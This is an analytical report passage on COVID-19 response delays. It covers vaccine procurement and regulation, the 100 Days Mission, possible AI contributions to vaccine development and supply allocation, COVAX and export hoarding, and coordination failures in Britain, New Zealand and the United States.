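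Regulators saved time by starting their review before the data were complete. At a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), its lead counsel described the "rolling review" used by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which authorises medicines in Britain. Manufacturers submitted data as they generated them, so the MHRA had already examined the laboratory work and early trials by the time the final results arrived. The inquiry's expert witnesses found that this did not make the vaccines or the trials any less safe or effective.

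The MHRA authorised Pfizer's vaccine 14 days after the final efficacy analysis, whereas a standard European review allows 210 days. The FDA followed nine days later, and the EU's regulator 10 days after that. These gaps were short compared with the 332 days, but they came at the start of a severe winter wave.

None of these changes needed new technology. Governments had to pay for factories that might stand idle, and regulators had to agree to read unfinished applications. Both could have done this earlier, though few vaccines would have justified the expense.

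### The Vaccine Taskforce

The UK government set up the Vaccine Taskforce in early April 2020 to secure vaccines for the whole population. According to the government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023), the taskforce recruited from the civil service, industry and universities, and a panel of four ministers made all the main spending decisions. The taskforce made its first deal, for the Oxford vaccine, on 17 May. In July it agreed a budget of £5.2 billion with the Treasury.

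There were about 200 candidate vaccines worldwide. Clive Dix, Bingham's deputy, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the taskforce assembled its expert team within weeks and that the team used a commercial database to sort through the candidates. The team first ruled out those that could not realistically enter human trials in 2020. An AI service could have done much of this sorting in a day, but the experts were also quick, and companies still had to agree to sell their vaccines.

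The taskforce chose seven vaccines that used several technologies, so that one technical problem would be unlikely to ruin them all. It had estimated that a single candidate had a 5% to 10% chance of proving safe and effective. If the seven outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one vaccine would succeed was between 30% (1 − 0.95⁷) and 52% (1 − 0.9⁷).

By September 2022 the MHRA had approved six of the taskforce's seven candidates. The taskforce may have been too pessimistic, or unusually good at choosing. But the candidates were less independent than their different technologies suggest, because all of them presented the spike protein to the immune system. Most were likely to work once spike proved to be a good target, but all seven could have failed if it had been as poor a target as HIV's surface protein has been so far.

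Six of the deals came before any company had announced efficacy results. The seventh, with Moderna, is dated 16 November, the day Moderna announced its results. The original orders totalled 367 million doses for 67 million people, so the government knowingly paid for vaccines it would not need.

In April 2026 Hallett called vaccines and dexamethasone "two of the success stories of the pandemic". She lists six causes for the vaccines' success. Decades of research, strong British science and existing expert networks predate the pandemic. The taskforces, the willingness to fund vaccines before they were known to work, and the MHRA's flexible approach took shape within months and are largely matters of coordination.

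The taskforce is good evidence that a government can build coordination quickly. The same ministers had waited through February and failed to connect the country's laboratories in March. The taskforce had advantages that those efforts lacked, including one clear goal, a large budget, and a few people who could approve a deal. Johnson told Bingham he hoped the first successful vaccine would "have a British flag on it". She replied that her task was to find one that worked, wherever it came from, which settled a conflict of aims that could have caused months of delay.

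It is weaker evidence that the taskforce sped up the vaccines' development. The government paid for the Oxford trials, which probably did speed them up. But Pfizer and BioNTech would almost certainly have tested their vaccine without Britain's order for 40 million doses, signed a week before the large trial began. For that vaccine, the taskforce mainly secured Britain earlier access to doses.

The decision also looks better because it succeeded. If all seven vaccines had failed, an inquiry might now be asking why ministers let a small group of outsiders guide the spending of billions of pounds. But the decision was sound given what ministers knew in July 2020, because even a 30% chance of ending the epidemic with vaccines was worth far more than £5.2 billion.

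Hallett recommends a permanent panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee preparations for the next pandemic and warns against letting the capability of 2020 "wither". The taskforce closed in September 2022 and other government bodies took over its work.

### A vaccine in 100 days

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, proposed the 100 Days Mission in 2021. The mission's goal is to have a safe and effective vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The G7 and G20 support it.

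In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) estimate what this would have achieved in 2020. Their model moves people between being susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered, and includes hospital care, vaccination and fading immunity. They fitted it to excess deaths (deaths above the number normally expected) in 180 countries and territories. They left out China because the detected epidemic began there and its population would have dominated the results.

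They then moved the first vaccinations to 20 April 2020, 100 days after the genome became public and 232 days earlier than in reality. In the main scenario, each country vaccinates people at its actual pace and keeps the same restrictions it had in reality. The earlier start averts 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021 (range 7.70 to 8.68 million), or 57% of the excess deaths in that period.

| Countries by income | Deaths averted | Per 1,000 people |
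|---|---|---|
| High | 1.33 million | 1.10 |
| Upper-middle | 1.94 million | 1.70 |
| Lower-middle | 4.80 million | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.26 million | 0.41 |

Rich countries gain less than lower-middle-income ones because the actual vaccines reached them in time to prevent most of the deaths that vaccines could prevent. Many poorer countries got their doses later and had vaccinated few people when the Delta variant arrived in 2021. The poorest countries have young populations, and young people are less likely to die of COVID-19.

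Barnsley and colleagues also modeled the 100-day vaccine with unlimited manufacturing and stronger health systems, with every country vaccinating at least 40% of its people in the first year. This raised the total deaths averted to 11.01 million, 2.68 million more than speed alone, but the comparison understates the effect of these improvements. The study has no scenario with them but without the 100-day vaccine, so it can't show how many people would have survived if the real vaccines had reached everyone faster.

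Governments would probably have lifted restrictions sooner if they had had a vaccine earlier. In a scenario where they lift restrictions as soon as they have vaccinated enough people, the 100-day vaccine averts 5.76 million deaths and gives each country an average of 70 more days without restrictions. If they lift restrictions more gradually and open schools first, it averts 7.12 million deaths.

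CEPI funded the study, although the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it. The ranges cover uncertainty within the model, but not the possibility that earlier vaccination would have changed which variants evolved or led people to take more risks.

A bigger problem is the assumption that vaccination would have gone at the same pace if it had started in April. Companies spent the months of testing building factories and making doses, and almost none of this would have been in place if a vaccine had been approved on 20 April. The 8.33 million is therefore better read as the combined value of faster development and faster preparation for manufacturing.

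### Can testing fit into 100 days?

Moderna's first volunteers received their second dose only a week before 20 April 2020. Doing the steps taken in 2020 more efficiently would have helped, but it could not have produced a tested vaccine by that date.

Suppose a vaccine could be designed instantly and approved overnight. Making a batch and checking the vials would still take 42 days, as it did for Moderna, which shipped its vials to NIH on 24 February. One small trial would take five weeks, with 21 days between doses and 14 for the immune response. If everyone in the large trial joined on the first day, it would take another 81 days to give two doses and follow participants for two months.

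42 + 35 + 81 = 158 days

This would have cut the 332 days to 158, mostly through faster decisions and recruitment, but that is still 58 days over the 100-day target. To meet the target, scientists would have to do some of the testing before the outbreak, or regulators would have to accept weaker evidence at first and let people at high risk be vaccinated while the large trial continued. Accepting weaker evidence might be reasonable in a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, but a harmful vaccine would damage trust in all the others.

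### AI in vaccine design

The most advanced example of AI design comes from the University of Cambridge, which in June 2026 announced the first human trial of a vaccine against the whole group of coronaviruses that includes SARS-CoV-2. The team gathered all available genetic sequences for the group and used machine learning to design an antigen, the part of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise. The antigen combines features common to the whole group, and the team hopes it will protect people against related viruses that have not yet infected humans.

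The university describes it as the first vaccine in human trials whose active component came entirely from computer simulations. An earlier vaccine, which South Korea approved in 2022, used a computer-designed particle to display a natural fragment of the spike.

The trial found no significant side effects in the 39 healthy adults, aged 18 to 50, who received the Cambridge vaccine. They developed immune responses to SARS-CoV-2, the original SARS virus and related bat viruses. These results are encouraging but don't show that the vaccine protects anyone. All the volunteers had already been vaccinated against SARS-CoV-2, so it is hard to tell how much the new antigen added. pharmaphorum's *First human trial backs AI-designed 'universal' vaccine* reports that the researchers acknowledge the vaccine has not shown broad or strong neutralising activity, meaning the ability of antibodies to block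 the viruses. A larger trial comes next.

The candidate's clever design didn't shorten its testing, and without a pandemic nobody was paying to speed it up. The ISRCTN register entry, *A phase I safety, immunogenicity and dose escalation study of the candidate*, dates the study from May 2020 to September 2024. The first version of the protocol in the register dates from September 2021, and the results came out almost five years later. Moderna, by contrast, went from a genome to its first volunteer in 65 days and to a large trial in 198.

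But slow testing matters much less if it happens before an outbreak. If a broad vaccine had passed its small trials by 2019, doctors could have started a large trial as soon as they had enough doses. Developing such vaccines in advance is the most valuable use of AI design for a virus like SARS-CoV-2, provided the next virus belongs to a family someone has prepared for.

### AI in trial preparation

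In late 2025, CEPI and PATH, a global health non-profit, began testing whether commercial AI tools could draft trial protocols. A protocol sets out who can join a trial, what they receive, and how researchers will measure the outcome. Wairimu (2026), a member of PATH's staff, says in *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* that ten companies submitted proposals. In February 2026 a committee began scoring them on technical performance, regulatory compliance, document quality, ease of use and readiness.

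The shortlisted companies then had to produce a protocol, a consent form and one other document for the same imaginary outbreak. The tools sped up early drafting, but experts still had to do substantial work to fill some gaps. CEPI and PATH have not published an estimate of the time saved, but are planning a pilot to measure it.

Using AI to write trial documents would probably bring only a modest gain. RECOVERY's organisers had a draft protocol within a week without it. Moderna shipped the vials for its first trial 21 days before the first injection, and the FDA gave permission nine days after the shipment. Better documents might have saved a few of those days. AI could help more in countries where few people know how to write an application that regulators will accept.

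CEPI's broader project, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, is also meant to bring AI tools for vaccine development together on one platform. If it works, it could reduce delays between steps, for example by feeding laboratory results straight into the next design. The project also depends on companies agreeing to share data that they usually keep secret.

AI might save more time by finding a correlate of protection, a measurement such as an antibody level that predicts whether a vaccine works. PATH's *Using artificial intelligence to accelerate vaccine development* points out that researchers could update COVID-19 boosters without lengthy trials because a blood test for antibodies reliably predicted protection. PATH is investigating whether teams of AI agents can help find correlates for other diseases.

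Researchers usually confirm a marker by comparing vaccinated people who fell ill with those who did not, and those data come from a large trial. For a new disease, a marker therefore helps most with the second vaccine or with a new variant. Regulators could use one to judge the first vaccine only if they were willing to accept a marker from a related virus.

### Which days AI could remove

The estimates below use the timetable of 2020. They are rough, and several of the savings overlap.

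| Use of AI | Days it could remove | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a vaccine after the outbreak | Up to 2 | Earlier research on a similar virus |
| Drafting trial documents | A few of Moderna's 38 days of checks and permissions | Reviewers who can keep up |
| Pandemic Preparedness Engine | Some of the 65 days before Moderna's first volunteer | Companies sharing data |
| Broad vaccine designed and tested in advance | Most of the 198 days before the large trials | The new virus belonging to the right family |
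| Correlate of protection | Most of Pfizer's 114-day large trial | A marker already known, and regulators who accept it |
| Checking data for the regulator | A few of the MHRA's 14 days | Data arriving early |

The services that could start work only after an outbreak would probably have saved one or two weeks in total, which would still have been worthwhile. Barnsley and colleagues' main estimate averages about 36,000 deaths averted per day of earlier vaccination, or about 360,000 for ten days. The true value of the last ten days could be well above or below that average, and manufacturers would also have needed the first doses ready ten days sooner to avert any of these deaths.

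## Making and sharing supplies and doses

Masks, gowns and vaccines failed to reach people who needed them because factories could not make enough, and because much of what they made went to countries that could pay early or that hosted the factories. These problems need different remedies, because a fair plan for sharing masks doesn't produce more of them, and a new factory may only give its host country a larger surplus.

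### Masks, gloves and gowns

In early February 2020, WHO's director-general warned of four- to six-month delays in supplies of face masks and protective suits. The Independent Panel estimates that manufacturing capacity fell 40% short of need in March, a gap that even perfect sharing between governments could not have closed. By April, 75 countries had imposed controls on exports of medical supplies and medicines.

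The Independent Panel's *Access to Essential Supplies* (2021), a background paper by its secretariat, explains why there was so little to share. Many governments had let their stockpiles run down after the 2009 flu pandemic turned out to be mild. France's stock of surgical masks fell from 1 billion in 2010 to 150 million in 2020, and its 600 million respirator masks had dwindled to none. China made about half the world's surgical masks. When the outbreak began, the Chinese government became the only customer of the country's main manufacturers and also bought much of the supply from elsewhere.

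Export controls then made the shortage worse. The United Arab Emirates, where WHO kept its own emergency stockpile, restricted exports, so WHO had to ask the country's health ministry for permission to ship it. Some governments cancelled orders that other countries had already secured. Prices of some items rose to more than 20 times their usual level. Richer countries bought the stock while poorer ones were still negotiating loans.

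One expert told the secretariat that suppliers had met only about 20% of the demand for protective equipment and test kits by June. The figure may exaggerate the unmet need, because a worried buyer who places the same order with three suppliers triples the apparent demand.

The United Nations set up a joint purchasing system for poorer countries, but slowly:

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the previous step |
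|---|---|---|
| 5 February | WHO warns other agencies of shortages | |
| 25 March | UN chiefs decide to create a supply task force | 49 |
| 13 April | The task force first meets | 19 |
| 5 May | WHO opens an online portal for orders | 22 |

From January to March, UN agencies delivered 1.8 million surgical masks. WHO estimated that the response required 89 million masks a month worldwide, so this was less than a day's supply. The joint supply system built later eventually provided about half of what poorer countries obtained, according to a survey of people involved. With better software, its portal might have opened two weeks sooner, but more than half of the 90 days had passed before anyone decided to build the system.

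Governments can help production grow quickly. India went from no manufacturers of protective equipment to more than 100 within a few months by recruiting clothing companies, easing transport rules, setting standards and spending public money.

### Britain's emergency buying

Britain ran short of equipment despite having money. Hallett (2026), in *Module 5 Report*, found that planners had designed the national stockpile for a 15-week wave of influenza. It was only for hospitals treating patients with symptoms, so care homes and family doctors had to buy their own equipment.

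Much of the stockpile was also missing or out of date. In October 2019, England had 22% of its target for aprons and 24% for gloves. Officials expected only a third of its 3.8 million masks to be usable by April 2020. Most of the UK had no gowns in its stockpile. In June 2019, an expert group had recommended buying 20 million, but the board responsible did not discuss this until October and did not start buying until February 2020. The first gowns arrived later that month, so nearly all the delay came before anyone placed an order.

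The government's second line of defence was a set of contracts with suppliers to deliver equipment shortly before hospitals needed it. Officials checked every six months that these suppliers could deliver, and activated the contracts on 31 January. The contracts failed when global supply chains collapsed, and there was no backup plan. Such checks are of limited use if the suppliers all depend on the same few factories, because suppliers that are reliable in normal times may all fail together in a pandemic.

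Britain then spent £14.9 billion on protective equipment. Hallett credits officials with obtaining equipment at the speed and scale the crisis demanded, but nearly two-thirds of the money was wasted. The waste, almost £10 billion, was nearly twice the Vaccine Taskforce's budget.

Offers from would-be suppliers overwhelmed the procurement teams. Officials created a High Priority Lane for offers that seemed especially credible, but in practice the lane favoured companies with connections to the government. Hallett found no evidence of corruption by ministers or officials in the final awards, but did find favourable treatment. Her findings on one supplier, PPE Medpro, remain unpublished because of a criminal investigation, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026).

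Buyers also could not easily see how much stock the country held, how fast hospitals were using it, or what was already on the way. One of Hallett's 11 recommendations is to give them real-time data that works across all four UK nations. This would reduce waste even if a global shortage persisted. It might also help other countries, because they can't get equipment that the UK has bought by mistake during a shortage.

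### How COVAX was meant to work

COVAX was the main international scheme for sharing vaccines. WHO and its partners launched it in April 2020 to pool countries' buying power. It would order many candidate vaccines before anyone knew which worked, then divide the successful ones among its members. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 low- and middle-income countries. COVAX planned to buy 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to vaccinate at least 20% of the people in those 92 countries.

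The pool insured countries against backing a vaccine that failed. Britain's taskforce had estimated that any single candidate had a 5% to 10% chance of success, so a country that could afford only one contract would probably have bought a failure. The richest countries had the least need for the pool because they could afford a range of vaccines on their own, but it, in turn, depended most on their money.

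According to the Independent Panel, COVAX had delivered only 30 million doses to at least 54 countries by mid-March 2021. COVAX expected 1.8 billion doses to cover 27% of people in 92 countries, so 30 million would have covered less than 0.5% of them. It had received 70 million doses by the end of May, according to Development and Cooperation's *Why February 2020 became the month of lost opportunities*.

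COVAX was late partly because it started without cash reserves, which limited its ability to sign early contracts, according to an article on the business news site Bizcommunity. Britain was already signing contracts in May 2020. By spring 2021, Britain, the EU, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had each secured enough doses to cover their populations about twice over.

These early purchases were only partly hoarding. The buyers did not know which vaccines would work, and their money helped companies build factories that later supplied everyone. But the purchases also meant that poorer countries got doses last, and few of the contracts required the buyers to pass on surplus doses.

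Then India, which COVAX had expected to supply many of its doses, stopped exporting vaccines during a surge of infections at home. *Assessing Global Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity*, a summary of research by the think tank Center for Global Development, calls this the clearest example of a factory's host country overriding existing agreements. COVAX did not receive large volumes until the third quarter of 2021, at least 205 days after the first dose in Coventry.

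Donations did not fill the gap. The Independent Panel had asked rich countries to redistribute 1 billion doses by 1 September 2021, but its *Losing time* (2021) reports that the poorest countries had received a quarter of that by November. Still, COVAX supplied 74% of the doses that low-income countries received during the pandemic.

### Too few doses, or too little sharing?

In spring 2021 there were too few doses for everyone, however governments divided them. The world had 5.7 billion people aged 16 or over, who needed about 11.4 billion doses at two each. By the end of April, health workers had given 1 billion. Shared equally, those doses would have fully vaccinated about 9% of this age group. That would still have been valuable, because countries could have started with the elderly and health workers.

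Manufacturers could not quickly bring more factories into production. Vaccines can need 200 to 300 components, such as filters, vials and the fatty particles that carry mRNA, and a shortage of any one of them can stop production. *What We Know (and Don't Know) About Global Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity* (Shafira and McDonnell, 2025) notes that Pfizer once spent five years and $600 million building a site in the United States. Restarting an idle factory also takes time, because its owner has to hire staff, rebuild supply chains and have the equipment approved again.

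By the end of the year, sharing had become the larger problem. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many deaths vaccines prevented between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. They fitted a transmission model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and inferred how fast the virus was spreading in each. They then reran the model without vaccines.

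| Countries by income | Fully vaccinated | Deaths averted | Deaths averted per 10,000 doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 69% | 8.0 million | 46 |
| Upper-middle | 50% | 4.2 million | 34 |
| Lower-middle | 30% | 7.4 million | 30 |
| Low | 4% | 0.18 million | 26 |

Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines averted 19.8 million deaths, or 63% of those that would otherwise have occurred. This is probably too high, because they assume that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, when many would have been more careful as deaths rose. Using only officially reported COVID-19 deaths, they estimate that vaccines averted 14.4 million.

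They also modelled every country meeting the coverage targets. In low-income countries, reaching COVAX's target of 20% would have averted 45% more deaths than vaccines actually did, or about 81,000 more on their main estimate. Reaching WHO's target of 40% would have averted 111% more, or about 200,000 on the same estimate.

Meeting the lower target of 20% coverage would not have required much sacrifice. Watson and colleagues' figures imply that low-income countries, with about 665 million people, needed roughly 220 million more doses to reach it, or about 13% of the 1.7 billion doses that high-income countries used that year. Reaching 40% everywhere would have taken slightly more doses than existed, even with equal sharing, because average coverage across all the countries in the study was 38%.

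The table averages the benefit over all the doses a country used, and by that measure doses seem to have done more good in rich countries, which have older populations. But sharing would have moved the last doses, which rich countries gave mostly to younger adults and a poor country could have given to its elderly first.

The estimates for the missed targets probably understate the value of early sharing. Watson and colleagues scaled up each country's actual vaccination programme by a constant factor, so a country that started late also starts late in the model. But they assumed that clinics could have used all the extra doses, although some donated vaccines arrived close to their expiry dates and some people did not want them. Deaths in low-income countries are poorly recorded too. The estimate of lives saved there by actual vaccination falls from 180,000 to 20,000 when it is based only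 on reported deaths.

### Why governments hoard

A small example shows why governments keep supplies even when they would all be better off sharing. Two countries each have a vaccine factory that needs parts from the other country. If both allow exports, the factories run at full speed and each country gets 8 million doses a month. If only one bans exports, it gets 10 million and the other gets 2 million. If both ban exports, both factories run short of parts and each country gets 5 million.

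| A's doses, B's doses (millions) | B shares | B hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A hoards** | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

A gets more doses by hoarding, whatever B does. Hoarding gets A 10 million instead of 8 million if B shares, and 5 million instead of 2 million if B hoards. B faces the same choice, so both hoard and get 5 million each, although they could have had 8 million each by sharing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to share doesn't help, because each country still gains by breaking it. A penalty worth more than 3 million doses would make sharing the better choice whatever the other country does.

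When countries deal with each other repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation can partly replace a penalty. If B responds to A's ban by hoarding from the next month, A gains 2 million doses in the first month and loses 3 million in every later month. A then does better by sharing if it values each month at least 40% as much as the one before. If B takes four months to notice the ban, that threshold rises to about 80%. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain when hoarding is detected quickly, but a minister whose hospitals are filling up may care very little about doses four months away.

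Most poor countries are in a worse position than B, because they have no factory and nothing to withhold. One of Shafira and McDonnell's interviewees suggested spreading the production of components across many countries, so that more of them have leverage. This would make an export ban more damaging to the country that imposed it, but more countries could then stop production.

### What bounded AI services could do

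An AI service could have helped most with purchasing in Britain. It could have checked each offer's certificates, company records and prices against the same criteria within minutes, which would have removed much of the reason for a High Priority Lane. It could also have compared stocks, expiry dates and usage every day. In mid-March 2020, officials calculated that England's aprons and some of its masks would run out in less than two weeks. With the right data, the service could have warned of this in January under a range of scenarios, although buyers would still have faced a global shortage.

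Even a sophisticated forecast of demand can mislead if the data are poor. Experts criticised WHO's forecasting tool for ignoring how much equipment each country could use. Nobody had collected good data on hospitals' oxygen supplies, so countries ordered too many ventilators and too little of the other equipment needed to give patients oxygen. Even after hospitals were surveyed, WHO could not share the results without each country's consent.

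A service could also match stocks to needs across countries. The UN system's formula for dividing supplies did not account for cases or deaths, and Latin America received a much smaller share of tests and protective equipment than its share of cases. Software can easily include those numbers, but governments would have to agree on how to weigh them, since a formula based on recorded cases gives more supplies to countries that test more.

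For vaccines, the Center for Global Development proposes regular stress tests and a confidential database of manufacturing capacity, run by a neutral organisation. An AI service could simulate a ban on filter exports, for example, and identify which factories would stop first. Shafira and McDonnell reviewed 17 studies of vaccine manufacturing and found that 14 relied on one-time surveys of manufacturers and none modelled shortages in real time. But companies may have commercial reasons to overstate or understate their capacity, which would make the simulations less accurate.

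Better information would not have fixed the main problem. Shafira and McDonnell say that missing data made unfair allocations harder to challenge but was not the primary reason for the slow and unequal rollout. An AI service could not have stopped India's export ban, even by showing the government exactly how many people abroad would miss their doses. A commitment is binding only if somebody can penalize a government that breaks it, and governments have given no software or international body that power over vaccine exports.

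### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it isn't in force. Countries can't sign it until they have adopted an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), and 60 of them must then ratify it.

Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for fairer access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. The agreement's goal is for participating manufacturers to make 20% of their output available to WHO during a pandemic.

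In September 2026, negotiators still disagreed about some basic points, including what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, what countries must do when they detect one, and which laboratories and databases would take part (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After another round in November, WHO announced that its members still aimed to finish the annex for the assembly in May 2027.

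Some critics doubt the bargain would work. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, argues that companies can often get a pathogen from another source and that tracking who used which sequence may be impractical. Moderna's work in January 2020 supports this, since the company designed its vaccine from a genome anyone could download. Love also warns that restricting access to information would slow research.

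He would instead require companies to share their products as a condition of authorising and selling them. This would be easier to enforce, because a company can't avoid the regulator in a country where it wants to sell. But it would work best in large, rich markets, whose governments bought most of the early doses. A poor country that refused to authorise a vaccine until the company shared more of it would mainly hurt its own people.

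Governments that ignored contracts in 2021 could ignore even a finished agreement in a severe pandemic. The agreement would still improve on COVAX if it settled funding and the division of doses in advance, so that nobody had to raise money while rich countries were signing contracts. In the example of the two countries, it would also make hoarding less attractive if breaking the agreement damaged a government's reputation or its access to other countries' supplies.

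### Classifying the delay

The shortage of protective equipment in spring 2020 was mainly a failure of capacity. Even if every government had agreed on the same plan in March, the world would still have lacked 40% of what it needed. There was also a failure of coordination, because export controls and competitive buying determined who went without. Britain lacked gowns because decisions had moved slowly through a chain of committees before the pandemic.

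Vaccines were also scarce until about the middle of 2021, mainly because production capacity was limited. After that, the delay in vaccinating the poorest countries was largely a failure of coordination, since a modest share of rich countries' doses would have met COVAX's target. This failure differed from those in testing and drug trials, where people mostly wanted the same outcome but lacked a common plan. Governments knew poor countries needed vaccines, but many chose to serve their own citizens first.

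Some of this was also decision failure, because a government with twice the doses its population needed could have donated the surplus without anyone else's agreement. India's export ban is easier to excuse, because most Indians were still unvaccinated when the Delta variant filled the country's hospitals.

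## Keeping many institutions working together

Some coordination happens once, as when a government signs a vaccine contract or a group of hospitals joins one trial. A pandemic also needs coordination that lasts for months or years, while the virus, the evidence and the public mood keep changing. This involves at least five tasks:

- assigning roles, so that everyone knows who does what and who has the final say
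- sharing one picture of events, such as a single count of cases and hospital beds
- settling disputes between bodies with different interests
- revising the plan when it no longer fits the facts
- keeping the public's consent to restrictions, tests and vaccines

A failure in one task often causes trouble in another. Two mayors who disagree about closing restaurants will struggle to reach agreement if they use different case counts. A government that changes its plan without explaining why may lose the consent it needs to carry out the new one.

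### Britain's emergency committee

COBR mostly deals with sudden events such as floods and terrorist attacks. According to the Institute for Government, the UK inquiry found it poorly suited to a long crisis like a pandemic. People largely agree on the aim in a flood, and the worst is usually over within days, whereas ministers in a pandemic must choose between conflicting aims and keep checking whether the choice still makes sense. The inquiry did not say in detail which structures should manage a long crisis, so the government still has to design them.

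Scientific advisers need to know the government's aims too. Ferguson's evidence suggests that SAGE lacked a clear objective in early 2020. Suppose modellers expect 20,000 deaths with ten weeks of restrictions, or 50,000 with two weeks. The longer restrictions would save 30,000 lives but last eight more weeks, which is 3,750 lives saved per extra week. Advisers can calculate that number, but only ministers can decide whether it justifies the longer restrictions. If ministers don't say what they would accept, advisers have to guess, and may not examine options they think ministers would reject.

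The UK's four governments found it harder to work together after the first lockdown. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control their own public health measures, while the UK government decides for England and controls most of the borrowing that pays for economic support. On 10 May 2020, Boris Johnson replaced the slogan "Stay at home" with "Stay alert". The other three governments kept the old slogan, although many of their citizens watched the same television broadcasts as people in England.

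Money made the disagreements worse. Wales began a short lockdown on 23 October 2020 and asked the Treasury to start a new wage-support scheme about a week early to cover it. The Treasury refused, saying the tax authority could not manage the change in time. On 31 October, when Johnson announced a lockdown for England, the UK government extended its existing wage support across the UK. The Welsh government could close businesses but depended on the UK government to pay their workers.

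That month, Greater Manchester's leaders wanted £65 million to support people and businesses under stricter rules, and ministers offered £60 million. The two sides were only £5 million apart, less than £2 for each of the area's 2.8 million residents. Talks lasted about ten days before ministers imposed the rules anyway. If infections double every two weeks, they grow by about 64% in ten days. The area already had some restrictions, so infections probably grew less than this during the talks, but an agreed formula for financial support would have avoided most of the delay.

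Different policies in different places are not always a failure. Scotland might not have taken its quick local measures that autumn if all four governments had needed to agree. Separate decisions also let governments learn from one another. The four governments needed common data, early notice of one another's plans and a way to settle disputes about money, but none of these required identical rules.

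The UK Government says it broadly agrees with the inquiry's recommendations on decision-making and will track its progress on a public dashboard. It is hard to know whether ministers will use a new committee structure in an emergency, since in 2020 they already had an emergency committee and the prime minister could have chaired it sooner.

### New Zealand's late change of plan

New Zealand closed its border and locked down in March 2020 to eliminate the virus, and the strategy worked. *Covid-19 Inquiry*, a briefing by public health researchers Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues, quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that elimination saved many lives. The commission's first report, in November 2024, found that the country had spent less time in lockdown than many others and at first had relatively good social and economic results.

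The second report, released on 10 March 2026, covers February 2021 to October 2022, when the more contagious Delta and Omicron variants arrived. It still finds that the response was effective, but also that the government was sometimes slow to adapt. In Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*, a collection of expert reactions, the modeller Michael Plank calls the exit from elimination "messy" and says the government should have planned and communicated it better. Plank provided modelling for the government during the pandemic, so he had little obvious reason to exaggerate the government's faults.

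The main test was in Auckland, which locked down on 17 August 2021, after Delta appeared, and remained under some form of lockdown until early December. The prime minister announced a move away from elimination on 4 October, almost seven weeks after the lockdown began. The commission thought a more structured review could have led the government to consider a different strategy sooner.

The possible gain was therefore some part of those seven weeks, and an earlier announcement would not have shortened the lockdown by the same number of days. Only about a fifth of New Zealanders were fully vaccinated in mid-August, so lifting restrictions then would have exposed millions of people who could be vaccinated within a few months. The government had reason to wait, even if it could have explained sooner what it was waiting for.

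The country also kept relying on PCR tests after it stopped trying to eliminate the virus. Elimination had required very accurate results for contact tracing, but once the virus was spreading widely, people needed quick tests to decide whether to go to work. The commission found that officials were slow to approve alternatives and to let companies import tests. In early 2022, demand overwhelmed the PCR system.

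To prevent such delays, the commission recommends that governments describe elimination as temporary from the start. It also recommends an outside trigger for regular reviews of the strategy, such as a legal duty to report to Parliament or an independent review board. A fixed schedule limits how long an outdated plan can go unexamined. With a review every six weeks, a change in circumstances at a random moment would be reviewed three weeks later on average and six weeks later at most. Ministers could still reject a review's findings.

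Consent weakened as the restrictions continued. In February 2022, protesters occupied the grounds of Parliament. The commission found that vaccine requirements were a valid measure, but that some came too slowly, some lasted too long and some went too far. Helen Petousis-Harris, a vaccine researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre, said one of the commission's most important findings was that presenting the government as the "single source of truth" backfired. When officials project false certainty and are embarrassed to update their advice, people look for information elsewhere.

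Ministries need to share the same figures, but the public also needs to hear how uncertain those figures are and why advice has changed. Using too many channels can also make warnings easy to miss. Petousis-Harris notes that officials acted promptly on evidence that the vaccine could, very rarely, cause inflammation of the heart, but that their warnings were scattered across several official sources and did not always stand out to the people giving the injections.

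### Leadership and data in the United States

In the United States, 34 experts formed the Covid Crisis Group to prepare for a national commission. Congress did not create one, so the group published its own findings in *Lessons from the Covid War* (2023). The group argues that American science was far ahead of the country's ability to organise itself and apply what scientists knew. It also argues that President Trump's conduct worsened existing weaknesses but did not create them.

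In January 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk activities. The GAO had been finding problems for more than a decade, including unclear roles, incomplete data and inconsistent communication. These problems correspond closely to three of the five tasks.

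The confusion about roles began with the first flights home from Wuhan. In a 2021 report, GAO found that agencies within the health department had not agreed which of them was in charge of the returning Americans, and that the resulting problems put passengers, staff and nearby communities at risk. These agencies were all in one department, where a single official had the authority to settle the question.

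Leadership of the response then changed repeatedly. The health secretary led the White House task force from late January 2020, and the vice president took over on 26 February. On 19 March the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which normally handles disasters such as hurricanes, became responsible for coordinating operations. Each change may have been an improvement, but state officials had to learn whom to call for tests or ventilators while cases were growing rapidly.

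The country also lacked a shared set of figures. States counted tests and deaths differently, and CDC could not compel them to send complete data. Journalists and volunteers started the COVID Tracking Project, which gathered numbers from state websites every day for a year. In July 2020, the federal health department told hospitals to stop reporting to CDC's system and use a new one. The old system had gaps, but the switch came during a summer surge, when hospitals had few staff to spare.

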